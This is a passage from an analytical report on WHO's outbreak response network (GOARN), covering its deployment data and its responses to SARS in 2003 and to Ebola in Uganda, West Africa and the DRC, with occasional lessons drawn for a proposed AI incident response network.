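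Some countries have dealt with part of the problem nationally. After the West African Ebola epidemic, Japan's government decided to train more people for international responses, and the country now has its own roster for GOARN. Focal points from 15 of Japan's 17 GOARN partners met in November 2022, and partners agreed to improve the roster and meet every year (Iwasaki, Salmon and colleagues, 2024, *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) focal point engagement meeting*). In Australia, institutions pass on GOARN's requests by instant messaging and keep informal lists of interested staff. Australia and Japan sent more experts than any other countries in the Western Pacific data, so these practices may well help, but it probably helps more that both countries are rich and have many trained epidemiologists.

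### The thin record for 2025 and 2026

Salmon and Effler's data stop just before the American withdrawal and the cuts at WHO, so they can't show how either has affected deployments. The 2026 Ebola epidemic, which had reached 5,584 confirmed cases in the DRC by 23 August, would be the obvious place to look. *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a weekly WHO situation report, named GOARN among more than ten organisations and groups that were supplying experts, laboratory support and other help, but didn't give the number of GOARN deployments.

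Counting them would be difficult in any case, because GOARN's partners don't always send experts through GOARN. In May the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), a partner, arranged directly with Africa's disease control agency to send an expert to the agency's headquarters. ECDC was also talking to GOARN about sending more people to the DRC and Uganda, according to The Brussels Times' *EU joins battle against DRC Ebola crisis as cases soar amid insecurity* (2026). In September ECDC (2026) announced that it was sending experts to the centre of the outbreak. GOARN's records might include some of these people and not others, even though ECDC employs them all.

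Demand for experts is clear from WHO's plan in August to put 100 more epidemiologists into the affected health zones, with over 500 community health workers to help them trace contacts (Orlando Advocate's *Ebola*). Those 100 are more than seven times the number of experts of all kinds that GOARN has had in the field on an average day. WHO could hire many of them within the DRC, and probably should, since local epidemiologists speak the languages and can stay for months. It is unrealistic to expect GOARN to fill a gap of that size alone.

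### What nobody has counted

These studies mostly measure how many people GOARN sent. They don't show how often it sent nobody, which a government would want to know before relying on the network. If a ministry asked for five experts and received two, the published figures would include the two deployments but not the three unfilled positions. The studies also don't show how many days passed between a request and an expert's arrival, although speed is the main reason to have a network.

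WHO could probably publish much of this. Requests and offers both go through the Knowledge Platform, so it should be possible to calculate what share of positions GOARN filled and how quickly. An AI network could publish these figures from its first year, before it has a reputation to protect.

Evidence of GOARN's effect on outbreaks is harder to obtain. Salmon and Effler conclude that the network has "proven highly effective", citing the number, variety and growth of deployments and the increase in partners. These figures measure activity, and a network could grow for 24 years even if its experts arrived too late to affect outbreaks. Salmon and Effler acknowledge elsewhere that they did not assess the direct impact of deployments, and refer readers to published reports on health outcomes. Salmon co-wrote the one report they cite, an account of the COVID-19 response in Kiribati.

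Salmon is an author of both deployment studies, the partner survey, and the reports on the Australian and Japanese meetings. All five papers appeared in the same special edition of a journal on the Western Pacific, for which she also wrote the editorial. They therefore shouldn't count as five independent confirmations that the network works. This doesn't make their figures wrong. The papers also include findings that reflect badly on GOARN, such as the unqualified candidates and the partners with no arrangements for releasing staff, and these deserve more trust than the praise.

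An independent evaluation would have to estimate what would have happened without the foreign experts. That is very difficult because countries ask for help when an outbreak is already serious, so outbreaks with GOARN teams may well look worse than those without. Evaluators could instead compare similar districts that received an expert at different times, or interview national staff, in confidence and without WHO present, about which experts changed a decision. Interviews would be cheap, and they would also suit AI incidents, since there may be too few of those for statistical analysis.

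## SARS in 2003: field teams and linked laboratories

In 2003 GOARN faced its first large international outbreak of an unknown disease. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia that often put patients in intensive care, infected 8,098 people and killed 774 between November 2002 and July 2003, according to GAO's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004). GAO, which audits US government programmes for Congress, interviewed officials in Beijing, Guangdong, Hong Kong and Taipei, so its account is a useful check on WHO's, although it relied on WHO staff for much of its information about GOARN.

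### From Guangdong to Hanoi

The first known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in China's southern province of Guangdong. A week later, a participant from Guangdong at a workshop in Beijing told a WHO influenza specialist about a serious outbreak that was killing patients and infecting hospital staff. In December, WHO asked the Chinese government about influenza, and the government replied that levels were normal. That may have been true, since the disease wasn't influenza.

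By 23 January, officials in Guangdong knew enough to write a report on how the disease spread, its symptoms and how to prevent it. They circulated the report to the province's hospitals but not to WHO or neighbouring Hong Kong. On 11 February China's health ministry told WHO of 305 cases and five deaths. About 30% of the cases were in health workers, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), an account from May 2003, during the outbreak.

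On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, already ill. He infected at least 16 people there, some of whom carried the disease to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. One of them, a businessman, entered the private French Hospital in Hanoi on 26 February. Carlo Urbani, an epidemiologist in WHO's Hanoi office, went to help, and on 28 February he warned WHO's regional office in Manila. Urbani caught SARS and died a month later. The warning that set off the international response came from an official already working in the country, before any GOARN team arrived.

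A WHO team reached Hanoi on 8 March, when 14 of the hospital's staff were ill. Another team arrived in Hong Kong in early March (WHO, 2003). On 12 March WHO warned the world about a severe pneumonia of unknown cause that was spreading among hospital workers, and the next day it sent an emergency alert to GOARN's partners.

WHO issued a second, stronger alert on 15 March, when it had reports of more than 150 cases. It named the disease, told doctors how to recognise a case and asked travellers to watch for symptoms. On 2 April it advised people to postpone all but essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong.

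### The field teams

WHO wrote that GOARN teams were supporting "all the main outbreak sites" by 20 March. These can't have included Guangdong, because no WHO team reached it until 3 April. Elsewhere the network was fast. According to GAO, WHO processed contracts and sent teams into the field within 48 hours of a request. Few figures measure GOARN's speed, and this one excludes any time a government took to ask for help.

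Governments mostly wanted senior, experienced people. A team of five in China reviewed clinical and epidemiological data to improve case detection in Guangdong. A team of four in Hong Kong included environmental engineers, who helped investigate how SARS spread through a housing complex where more than 200 residents fell ill. In Beijing and Hanoi, GOARN experts reinforced WHO's country offices, which advised on contact tracing, infection control in hospitals and how to classify cases.

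The number of experts who went is hard to establish. GAO counted 115 under GOARN, from 26 institutions in 17 countries, and another 80 whom WHO's Western Pacific office helped to send. The Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) collects papers from a US workshop. In it, WHO staff gave the regional office's total as 116, and two CDC officials, LeDuc and Pflieger, counted the people their own agency had sent. Salmon and Effler found far fewer GOARN deployments in WHO's records.

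| Source | Who was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Experts sent under GOARN | 115 |
| GAO | Further experts sent with the regional office's help | 80 |
| WHO staff, in Institute of Medicine | Short-term consultants sent by the regional office | 116 |
| Salmon and Effler | GOARN deployments to China, Singapore and Viet Nam | 78 (22 from the region, 56 from outside) |
| WHO's regional timeline | GOARN experts in the same three countries | 78 (30 from the region) |
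| CDC officials, in Institute of Medicine | CDC staff sent abroad, through GOARN or directly | 84 people on 92 deployments |

Taiwan probably explains most of the gap between 115 and 78. GAO wrote that CDC supplied about two-thirds of the 115, or roughly 77 people. But by CDC's count, only 38 of its deployments went to mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Viet Nam. Another 30 went to Taiwan, and CDC sent those people directly. If GAO's figure includes the Taiwan group and CDC staff in places such as Canada and the Philippines, removing them leaves about 76 experts, close to Salmon and Effler's 78. The Institute of Medicine's summary seems to combine the two groups in the same way, since it credits GOARN with all 84 CDC staff.

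The counts don't match exactly. CDC listed five deployments to Singapore, but Salmon and Effler list only three from outside the region in 24 years, so at least two CDC staff either went directly or are missing from WHO's records. The regional office's figures of 80 and 116 are harder to reconcile. GOARN's experts also travel on WHO consultant contracts, so the 116 consultants may include some of them, and adding the regional figure to GOARN's could count people twice.

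If these figures are roughly right, one American agency, CDC, supplied almost half of the GOARN experts in the three countries. A senior CDC official told GAO that the agency might not have been able to release as many people if the United States had had many cases of its own. Even without a large outbreak at home, CDC began to run short of staff and looked for replacements in state health departments, hospitals and universities. LeDuc and Pflieger wrote that the outbreak peaked before the shortage became serious.

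GOARN was also short of staff. WHO officials in China told GAO that they couldn't get experienced epidemiologists or specialists in hospital infection control through the network, and eventually looked outside it. Some partners complained that GOARN, the regional office and WHO's country offices sent them poorly coordinated requests for staff. When WHO saw a draft of the audit, it objected that limited resources had "challenged" its response but not constrained it. GAO replied that being unable to find the right staff or sustain the response was a significant constraint. GAO seems right, because WHO had to look outside the network for specialists it needed.

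### Access in Viet Nam and China

Both countries eventually cooperated with WHO, but at very different speeds.

| | Viet Nam | China |
|---|---|---|
| First known case | 26 February (admitted to hospital) | 16 November |
| WHO learns of it | 28 February, from its own official | Rumours in November, official report on 11 February |
| WHO team arrives in the country | 8 March | 23 February |
| WHO staff reach the centre of the outbreak | By 28 February | 3 April (Guangdong) |
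| Situation in late April | Local spread stopped on 28 April | More cases than the rest of the world combined by 30 April |

China let a team into Beijing 13 days before one reached Hanoi. But the authorities gave the team little information and refused for 38 days to let it travel to Guangdong, the province where the outbreak had begun.

Pressure from WHO, the US government and the international media helped change China's position. In late March China reported that Guangdong had 792 cases by the end of February, more than twice the number it had first given. It allowed the team into Guangdong on 2 April, and on 15 April it allowed a team into Beijing's military hospitals, which were reportedly treating many SARS patients. The next day that team estimated that Beijing might have as many as 200 cases, when the official count was 37. On 20 April the government announced 339 previously undisclosed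 cases, and at about the same time removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. Political pressure was already strong, so the visit may not have caused the admission. Still, this is one of the few points in the response where foreign experts seem to have influenced an important decision.

Viet Nam's outbreak was much smaller. According to a status report that a United States Embassy posted in April 2003, the number of cases stayed at 58 for ten days from 24 March, until doctors found another patient in a provincial hospital. On 28 April Viet Nam became the first country to contain SARS. WHO credited prompt and open reporting, an early request for help and strong political commitment. GAO wrote only that early cooperation "may have contributed" to a less severe outbreak.

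GAO's caution is sensible, because Viet Nam's outbreak was also easier to contain. All its cases could be traced to one patient in one hospital, and a WHO epidemiologist saw the danger within days. In China the disease had been spreading for three months before the government reported it, so openness at the end of February wouldn't have kept the outbreak as small as Viet Nam's.

Earlier information from Guangdong might have helped more than earlier access to it. By the time the first team was waiting in Beijing, the sick doctor had already been to the Hong Kong hotel. But the provincial report was dated 23 January, four weeks before he travelled. If staff in Hong Kong's hospitals had read it, they might have worn masks and isolated the first patients. Similarly, in an AI incident, a company's early technical report to other countries could prevent more harm than a visiting team that arrives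 after the failure has spread.

Governments had economic reasons to keep quiet about outbreaks. GAO collected estimates that SARS cost Asian economies between $11 billion and $18 billion, with the worst losses in travel and tourism. WHO officials told GAO that in past epidemics, fear of such losses had led some countries to hide outbreaks and refuse help. WHO's travel advice increased the losses a government risked by reporting cases, and officials in Canada, Hong Kong and Taiwan complained that WHO had based the advice on weak evidence and hadn't explained how it decided.

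Taiwan, which wasn't a member of WHO, asked it for help in March. WHO passed the request to CDC, whose first team arrived in the middle of the month. CDC's epidemiologists found that Taiwan's slow system for classifying cases had created a large backlog. They recommended sorting patients into "suspect" and "probable" cases, so that hospitals could isolate people without waiting for a confirmed diagnosis. WHO sent its own officials only on 3 May, when Taiwan already had about 100 probable cases. An AI incident network that admits only recognised states could leave similar gaps, and it might not have a partner as large as CDC to fill them.

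### Laboratories that worked as one

Nobody yet knew what caused SARS. WHO's influenza laboratories had ruled out influenza after testing samples from the businessman in Hanoi and other patients. On 17 March WHO linked 11 laboratories in nine countries to look for the cause. (GAO counts 13 laboratories, also in nine countries.) WHO modelled the group on its influenza network and chose members from it, which meant that many of the scientists already had a way of working together. This helps explain how WHO could start the group within days of the global alert.

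The laboratories held a daily conference call and posted their findings on a secure website, so members could compare results within hours and avoid repeating each other's failed tests. WHO also helped them obtain patient samples, but LeDuc and Pflieger reported serious difficulties in acquiring and transporting them.

Confidentiality made this openness possible, because the secure site let members show each other preliminary results without releasing them to the public or to rival scientists. WHO wrote that the laboratories set aside their natural competition "for publication and prestige". They don't seem to have given up credit altogether, since several recognised the virus almost simultaneously and more than one team published its own paper. Being able to share a result early and still get recognition for it later may have made the arrangement easier to accept.

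On 27 March, ten days after the network began, its members reported that several studies pointed to a new coronavirus, from a family that also causes some common colds. On 16 April, WHO announced that the virus had been conclusively identified (another passage in the same WHO document gives 17 April). The laboratories published its complete genetic sequence soon afterwards. Although modern genetic tools were available, scientists first isolated the virus by an old method, putting patient samples into cell cultures and laboratory animals.

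WHO set up two similar groups, one for clinicians treating patients and one for epidemiologists studying the disease's spread. More than 50 clinicians in 14 countries compared cases, helped define the disease and wrote infection control guidelines. They also compared treatments, but without proper trials they couldn't establish which ones worked. The epidemiology group had 32 members from 11 institutions. Field team members joined its daily calls, so findings from a hospital in Hanoi could quickly change the advice for one in Singapore. The group refined the case definition, tracked patients who had travelled, and studied which control measures worked best in different countries.

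China joined these groups on 28 March, five days before it let a foreign team travel to Guangdong. Working remotely may have been politically easier for China than admitting investigators. This is encouraging for remote help with AI incidents, though the developer would still control access to its model.

### Who deserves the credit

WHO's alerts probably did more to contain SARS than GOARN's field teams did. Hanoi, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto received their first patients before the alerts, and hospital staff treated them without protection. According to WHO, every country that imported cases after 15 March either prevented further spread or kept it very low, except in some Chinese provinces. Many hospital staff said the alert was one reason they had recognised cases quickly.

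On 15 March, for example, Singapore told WHO that a sick doctor was flying home from New York. WHO identified the flight, and he went straight from a stopover in Frankfurt into isolation. His case caused no further spread in Germany, and the country had not needed a visiting team of experts.

The comparison between countries before and after the alert isn't a controlled experiment. The United States, for instance, had prepared its health system for emergencies after the anthrax letters of 2001, and some countries may have imported fewer infectious patients. GOARN also deserves some credit for the alerts, because WHO based them partly on what its teams had seen in Hanoi and Hong Kong.

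The field teams' effect is harder to see, because outbreaks ended both with and without them. Toronto, which isn't on WHO's list of places that received GOARN teams, also stopped its outbreak, with some help from CDC. In Singapore, where GOARN sent at most five people, the government used soldiers to trace contacts and enforce the quarantine of thousands. Hong Kong adapted a police computer system for contact tracing. A few dozen foreign advisers could improve such measures but couldn't have carried them out. WHO's own staff wrote in the Institute of Medicine volume that national authorities ultimately controlled SARS, with WHO as a catalyst and coordinator. This account is more persuasive than WHO's praise for its network because it gives most of the credit to national authorities.

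The laboratory network was a scientific success, but it may have contributed little to ending this outbreak. Viet Nam's cases levelled off three weeks before WHO announced the virus's identity. There was no vaccine or specific treatment, and in May all the available tests still had important limitations. Governments stopped SARS by finding sick people, isolating them and quarantining their contacts, which doctors could do without knowing the cause. Identifying the virus would have mattered far more if SARS had become endemic.

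The virus also made containment possible. Symptoms usually appeared within two to ten days, and isolating patients once they were ill was generally enough to stop the spread, which suggests that they infected few people beforehand. A small number of patients, like the doctor in Hong Kong, infected many others, so finding such people early prevented a large share of cases. The coronavirus that causes COVID-19 often spreads before people feel ill, and GOARN, though much larger by 2020, could not help the world contain it. The difference between the two viruses probably explains the different outcomes more than anything GOARN did.

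WHO officials told GAO that GOARN was usually busy with the next emergency and lacked the time and resources to review its missions afterwards and learn what had worked.

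## Ebola from Uganda in 2000 to West Africa and after

More than two years before SARS, GOARN sent one of its first missions to an Ebola outbreak in northern Uganda. Ebola spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is sick with it or has died of it, and it kills about half of those infected on average. Three related viruses cause most large outbreaks, according to *What we know about the latest Ebola outbreak* (Stockwell, 2026): Ebola virus (also called the Zaire strain), Sudan virus and Bundibugyo virus. The difference matters to responders because the licensed vaccine, Ervebo, reliably protects only against the Zaire strain.

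### Gulu, 2000

On 8 October 2000 Uganda's health ministry heard of an unusual and highly fatal disease in Gulu district. It immediately sent its own technical teams, according to Okware (2002), who worked at the ministry. Four days later samples went to a laboratory in South Africa, which identified Sudan virus.

By 18 October Uganda had reported 94 cases and 39 deaths. The ministry's national task force was in charge, and WHO coordinated the foreign help, according to WHO's *Ebola virus disease* (2000). The first foreign teams were small. CDC's *Ebola Outbreak in Uganda* (2000) announced that six investigators were on their way. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2000) had three medical staff and two logisticians in Gulu. Pattison's *Ebola outbreak* (2000) reported that WHO's own team of three brought gumboots, gowns, gloves and disinfectant. Guénaël Rodier, who led that team, co-wrote the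 2001 paper that explained why WHO needed the network.

Ugandan and foreign staff then divided into teams to treat patients, trace the outbreak, run a laboratory and teach the public about the disease (News On 6, *U.S. Experts Help Uganda on Ebola*, 2000). CDC ran the laboratory in one of Gulu's hospitals, so doctors no longer had to wait for results from South Africa. By 24 October, experts from French, German and Italian institutes were also working in the district, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2000).

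On 20 October officials said the spread was slowing. Four days later the count had reached 165 cases, and it eventually rose to 425. The disease killed 224 people, including Matthew Lukwiya, the Ugandan doctor who first recognised the outbreak. Lamunu, Lutwama and colleagues (2004), in *Containing a haemorrhagic fever epidemic*, date the end of the outbreak to January 2001.

The Gulu response was close to what GOARN's founders had in mind. The government asked for help early and stayed in charge, and a few dozen foreigners at most supplied skills and equipment that the district lacked. Ugandan officials and WHO staff wrote the main accounts, so they were partly judging their own work. But the outbreak did end within about four months, without a vaccine.

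### A false recovery in Guinea

The West African epidemic began in Guinea in late 2013, but nobody identified it as Ebola until 22 March 2014, when a laboratory in Lyon tested samples from MSF. GOARN's first team left for Guinea six days later, on 28 March, under a senior WHO epidemiologist, according to *Key events in the WHO response to the Ebola outbreak* (WHO, 2015).

By 5 May WHO had sent 112 experts to the region, 33 from GOARN partners and 68 through WHO's own surge system. Most went to Guinea. They included epidemiologists, laboratory staff and clinicians. WHO also sent anthropologists and public communication specialists because frightened communities were resisting the response.

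| Date in 2014 | Reported cases | What WHO and GOARN did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 168 in Guinea | WHO coordinated about 65 foreign experts there |
| Third week of April | 218 in Guinea, 35 in Liberia | WHO and GOARN sent more doctors to Guinea's main hospital |
| Mid-May | Fewer new patients at clinics | WHO wound down the GOARN response |
| Late May | First 16 in Sierra Leone | WHO prepared to reinforce the border area |
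| Late June | Over 600 in three countries | GOARN's Steering Committee asked WHO to lead more strongly |
| 8 August | About 1,800 | WHO declared an international emergency |

The wind-down in May is the most criticised decision in GOARN's history, although its extent is unclear. Honigsbaum's *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (2017) reports that the number of foreign experts doubled as the disease spread to neighbouring countries, and that the GOARN response ended by mid-May as fewer patients came to clinics. But GOARN had made 77 deployments to West Africa by 20 June, and its missions there were continuing. The 77 deployments can't be compared directly with the 33 experts in May, because one person can deploy twice and GOARN also sends WHO staff. GOARN seems more likely to have reduced its presence than to have left.

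On 19 May, Guinea's health minister told WHO's annual assembly that field investigations were producing "very encouraging results" and that five of the country's six main areas of transmission were coming under control. Within about two weeks, Sierra Leone had reported its first 16 cases and then more than twice as many.

A fall in the number of clinic patients was weak evidence that the disease was disappearing, because families were hiding sick relatives. Symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, and the usual rule is to wait 42 days without a new case before declaring an Ebola outbreak over. Guinea was far from meeting that standard in mid-May. An AI network would need a similar rule, since an AI agent that shows no activity may still have access to the systems it broke into.

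WHO had some excuse for expecting a small outbreak. Honigsbaum cites the global health scholar Kamradt-Scott as noting that WHO had sent an average of only two to five experts to the centres of earlier Ebola outbreaks. The response of April 2014 was unusually large by that standard, but still too small for an epidemic in three countries with open borders and cases in their capitals.

In late June MSF said publicly that the epidemic was out of control. On 23 June GOARN's Steering Committee, which included several MSF staff, agreed that WHO had to lead more forcefully. Its message reached WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, on 27 June. According to WHO, she then took personal responsibility for the response and raised it to the organisation's highest internal emergency level. The committee therefore influenced the response, but it could only ask WHO to act because it had no authority to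 send staff or take command itself.

WHO declared an international emergency only in August, 138 days after its first public report. (Its own timeline gives 9 August, and a later independent panel gives 8 August.) The immediate trigger was a sick passenger who carried the virus from Liberia to Lagos, Nigeria, on a flight in July. Until then, WHO had thought the disease was unlikely to spread beyond the three countries and their neighbours. More than 28,600 people eventually caught it, and roughly 94% of the reported cases came after the declaration.

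### What the experts couldn't supply

The total number of experts GOARN sent is hard to establish. *Infection prevention and control of the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, 2014–2015* gives more than 900, but a WHO summary in Infection Control Today gives more than 950 for technical experts in the three countries and doesn't assign them all to GOARN. The 900 may therefore include many of WHO's own staff and consultants. If partners had kept supplying the same share as in early May, they would account for fewer than 300 of the 900, though their share may have risen later as WHO ran out of people.

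Dahl, Kinzer and colleagues, in *CDC’s Response to the 2014–2016 Ebola Epidemic*, count about 1,450 CDC responders between July 2014 and March 2016, including 455 who went more than once. Even 900 would be fewer than this one American agency sent. CDC organised most of these deployments itself. *Safe and Effective Deployment of Personnel to Support the Ebola Response* reports that CDC's first small teams received limited support from GOARN and the local American embassies. At the end of July 2014, CDC decided to send at least 50 people within 30 days, and it had to change how it supported staff in the field.

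By September the response needed far more than advisers. WHO's head of health security, Keiji Fukuda, said on 3 September that there weren't enough doctors, nurses, drivers, contact tracers, ambulances or beds. GOARN had none of these in reserve. Five days later the American and British governments announced that they would build treatment centres in Liberia and Sierra Leone. By late October almost 900 US government staff had gone to the region and about 4,000 military personnel were due to deploy, according to *U.S. and International Health Responses*.

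Treatment centres were easier to build than to staff. So many doctors and nurses had caught Ebola that governments hesitated to send their own, particularly when nobody could guarantee good treatment for those who fell ill. Supplies were also short. Even a small treatment centre used hundreds of sets of protective clothing a day, and WHO struggled to get vehicles and fuel to remote areas. In September, the UN set up a special mission that soon opened an air route for staff and supplies.

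AI responders could face the same limit. They might tell a government which hospital computers to disconnect, but somebody else would have to supply clean machines and enough staff to keep the wards running on paper records.

GOARN's method also depends on a health ministry that can lead and a WHO office that can supervise, and West Africa often lacked both. In Guinea and Sierra Leone the ministries at times played only a nominal role, and in Sierra Leone the British military at first coordinated the response without civilian command. Adding experts to a response that nobody is running can worsen the confusion, because each new arrival needs instructions.

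### What the reviews concluded

In January 2015 WHO's member states asked for an assessment by outside experts. In its first report, in May, the six-member panel wrote that it was "still unclear" why warnings between about May and July 2014 had not led to an adequate response, as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015).

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) had an answer by July. It called the delay in declaring an emergency "significant and unjustifiable" and gave several causes:

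- Some national authorities at first denied cases or the size of the outbreak, partly for fear of the economic damage.
- WHO was reluctant to challenge governments, and critics had attacked it for declaring an emergency over the 2009 influenza pandemic.
- Experienced WHO staff had sent warnings after visiting the field, but these either never reached senior leaders or made too little impression on them.
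- Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small, so other governments paid little attention.

These findings deserve considerable weight because the panel interviewed senior WHO staff, governments and charities and visited all three countries. Its members were also blunt, although they had some reason to be polite because Chan had appointed them. The panel was less able to show how much harm the delay did, because that depends on how governments would have responded to an earlier declaration.

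In its own history, published six months earlier, WHO had argued that it was already responding and had issued warnings before the declaration. That is true, since its officials had called the outbreak exceptionally challenging in April. But the panel replied, in effect, that international mobilisation had not followed WHO's public warning. WHO did too little with the better information it gained from GOARN's early arrival.

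The panel reported complaints from all three countries that missions were too short. "Nothing creates more chaos in emergencies than constant, rapid turnover of personnel," it wrote, adding that some experts lacked the necessary skills and others didn't know who their supervisor was. GOARN missions typically lasted one to four weeks before the epidemic and have become longer since, so GOARN seems to have accepted that they were too short.

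The panel also found that WHO had no agreed rules before the epidemic for deployed staff's medical care, evacuation, insurance or death benefits. Officials had to negotiate these during the epidemic. GOARN's later terms set out insurance. An AI network could easily avoid this mistake by settling liability and insurance before its first mission.

The largest gap in expertise was in coordination and leadership. GOARN had noticed this shortage long before and started a course for team leaders in 2005. Either the course trained too few people or the epidemic was too large for the people it trained.

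MSF had warned earlier and more loudly than most, as the panel acknowledged. In a statement that MSF published when the report appeared, its president, Joanne Liu, agreed with much of the report but doubted that it would change anything in the field. She noted that there were still 20 to 25 new cases a week while everyone was discussing future epidemics. MSF was a GOARN partner with people on the Steering Committee, so its frustration is also evidence that a partner inside the network could see the danger but be unable to make WHO act.

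WHO (2015) welcomed the Ebola assessment panel's report and promised to review the International Health Regulations, including the panel's idea of an intermediate alert below a full emergency. It was already working on a global emergency workforce and a contingency fund, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *WHO Responds to Ebola Assessment Panel's Report* (2015).

According to the UN Evaluation Group, further reviews then drew on the panel's recommendations. The advisory group on WHO reform recommended a single emergency programme, with independent oversight and one chain of command from Geneva to the country offices. The review committee on the Regulations concluded in 2016 that governments and WHO had failed mainly by not carrying out the existing rules. It saw little need to rewrite them, though it too wanted an intermediate alert.

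### GOARN 2.0

WHO created its single emergency programme in 2016, and GOARN's support team now works within it. The network's own reform plans, which became known as "GOARN 2.0", emphasised training experts before they deploy, building up partners in each region and having more people ready to leave at short notice.

The panel had asked for a prequalified, fully trained workforce on standby, with GOARN as one part of it. GOARN has achieved some of this, since it has more partners and longer missions. But it still has to search for experts each time, and some partners have no arrangement for releasing them.

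Reforms that needed money have fared worse. Member states agreed in 2015 to create the contingency fund, but in May 2026 it was still far below its target. Governments never added the intermediate alert to the Regulations. Instead, they added a level above the existing alert, the "pandemic emergency", which does not bring help earlier.

The panel also considered creating a new agency for health emergencies, but preferred to repair WHO. It estimated that a new agency would take one to two years and at least $100 million to set up, and at least another $100 million a year in overheads. Delay and expense are also reasons to put an AI network inside an existing organisation, if there is one that both governments and developers accept.

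### The outbreaks since

Uganda has had two more outbreaks of Sudan virus. The government declared the first on 20 September 2022, and it ended on 11 January 2023, according to Medical Teams International's *Read our latest Ebola response coverage* (2023). The second lasted from January to April 2025 and killed four people. Both stayed small without a licensed vaccine, which is encouraging. But Uganda had also contained Sudan virus in Gulu before any of the reforms in Geneva, so its own experience may explain these results better than the reforms do.

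The DRC has been a much harder test. It has had two very large epidemics in its eastern provinces, as well as an outbreak in Kasai province in 2025 that killed 45 people.

| | West Africa, 2014–2016 | DRC, 2018–2020 | DRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Zaire strain | Zaire strain | Bundibugyo |
| Time from first announcement to international emergency | 138 days | 350 days | 2 days |
| Vaccine during the early response | None | Ervebo, then experimental | None licensed for this virus |
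| Deaths | Over 11,000 | About 2,300 | 6,082 by 29 November 2026 |

WHO took even longer to declare an emergency in 2019 than it had in 2014. But it had sent people and vaccine to the DRC from the start of that outbreak, so the delay probably mattered less.

In 2026 WHO acted almost at once. The DRC announced the outbreak on 15 May, and WHO declared an emergency on 17 May, when there were ten confirmed cases and 336 suspected ones. WHO sent 35 experts to the DRC and Uganda within days, according to Pulse Ghana's *WHO deploys 35 experts to DRC and Uganda amid 133 Ebola deaths*. By 22 May WHO and Africa's disease control agency, Africa CDC, had a joint management team, and the UN had allocated up to $60 million (allAfrica's *Ebola Risk 'Very High' in Eastern DR Congo As UN Intensifies Response*).

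The epidemic still grew, becoming the third largest on record by 16 July and the second largest, after West Africa's, by November. Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026), citing WHO figures, reported 12,366 confirmed cases in the DRC by 29 November. Cases and deaths in the first six months rose about twice as fast as they had in West Africa, according to a Reuters comparison in Báo Gia Lai's *Dịch Ebola tại Congo diễn biến nghiêm trọng* (2026). Better testing may explain some of the difference, since the number of laboratories rose from two to more than two dozen.

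The shortages of 2014 have partly eased. A joint UN and Africa CDC statement of 15 November, published in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), reported close to 2,000 treatment beds in 104 centres and more than 17,000 trained community health workers. Most of the places where the epidemic began had brought it under control. But two-thirds of confirmed deaths were happening outside treatment centres, which means many patients never used the beds or arrived too late to be helped.

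Coordination has remained a problem. By November, nearly 100 partner organisations were working in the affected areas. Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, called coordination between the DRC and its donors "a collective failure", according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). Africa CDC co-leads the international response, so he was partly admitting his own agency's failure. He also said that more than 80% of new cases were people whom nobody had listed as contacts of an earlier patient. The reforms clarified WHO's chain of command over its own staff, but could not give it authority over donors, charities and other governments.

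### Attacks on responders

Violence has made both large Congolese epidemics harder to control. Between 2018 and 2020, armed groups and angry residents repeatedly attacked treatment centres and health workers in the east. In April 2019, gunmen at a hospital in Butembo killed Richard Mouzoko, a Cameroonian epidemiologist sent by WHO.

WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) named rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. One attack, at Cantine-Aloya, killed 66 civilians, including three health workers. Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026) reported that fighting in November 2026 trapped health workers in a maternity ward for more than 24 hours, and that WHO temporarily moved its Ebola team out of the Mongbwalu area. When a team leaves, contact tracing stops, and the virus can spread undetected until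 the team returns.

Some attackers belong to armed groups, but others are frightened or grieving residents. In May relatives burned a hospital in Ituri province after the authorities refused to release a body that might have been infectious. Armed guards may protect staff from armed groups, but they could easily increase the suspicion that leads residents to attack. The 2015 panel's conclusion that WHO should have made more use of anthropologists and local leaders applies here too.

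Danger also reduces the supply of experts. GOARN can send an expert only if both the expert and their employer accept the risk, and a university may reasonably refuse to send a lecturer into a war zone. Congolese staff, who do most of the work and face most of the danger, have less choice. Some went on strike in 2026 because their pay was late.

### What these histories can show about cause

A case history can establish the order of events and show what responders lacked. WHO officials said in September 2014 that they had too few beds and nurses, and there is little reason to doubt them. It is much harder to estimate how many more people would have lived if GOARN had kept every expert in Guinea that May. The experts might have found the chains of infection leading into Sierra Leone, or there might have been too few experts to follow those chains across the border.

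The 2026 outbreak is only one case, but it shows that an early emergency declaration isn't enough by itself. WHO declared an emergency two days after the DRC announced the outbreak, and the disease still killed thousands. Many critics of WHO in 2014 had concentrated on its late declaration. An early declaration may help, but it can't make up for late detection, a war and the lack of a vaccine.

Bundibugyo virus reached Uganda at the same time, causing 20 confirmed cases and two deaths before the outbreak there ended in July. Early that month, Uganda was already sending health workers and two mobile laboratories to the DRC (Musenze, 2026, *Uganda deploys medics, mobile labs to DRC to help contain outbreak*). Neither country had a licensed vaccine, so the lack of one can't fully explain the Congolese epidemic. Nor can inexperience, since this was the DRC's 17th Ebola outbreak. Uganda probably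 did better because it had few imported cases, found them early and could trace their contacts without crossing a front line. WHO sent experts to both countries, so their presence doesn't explain why only Uganda's outbreak ended.

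## What nuclear and cyber response teams add

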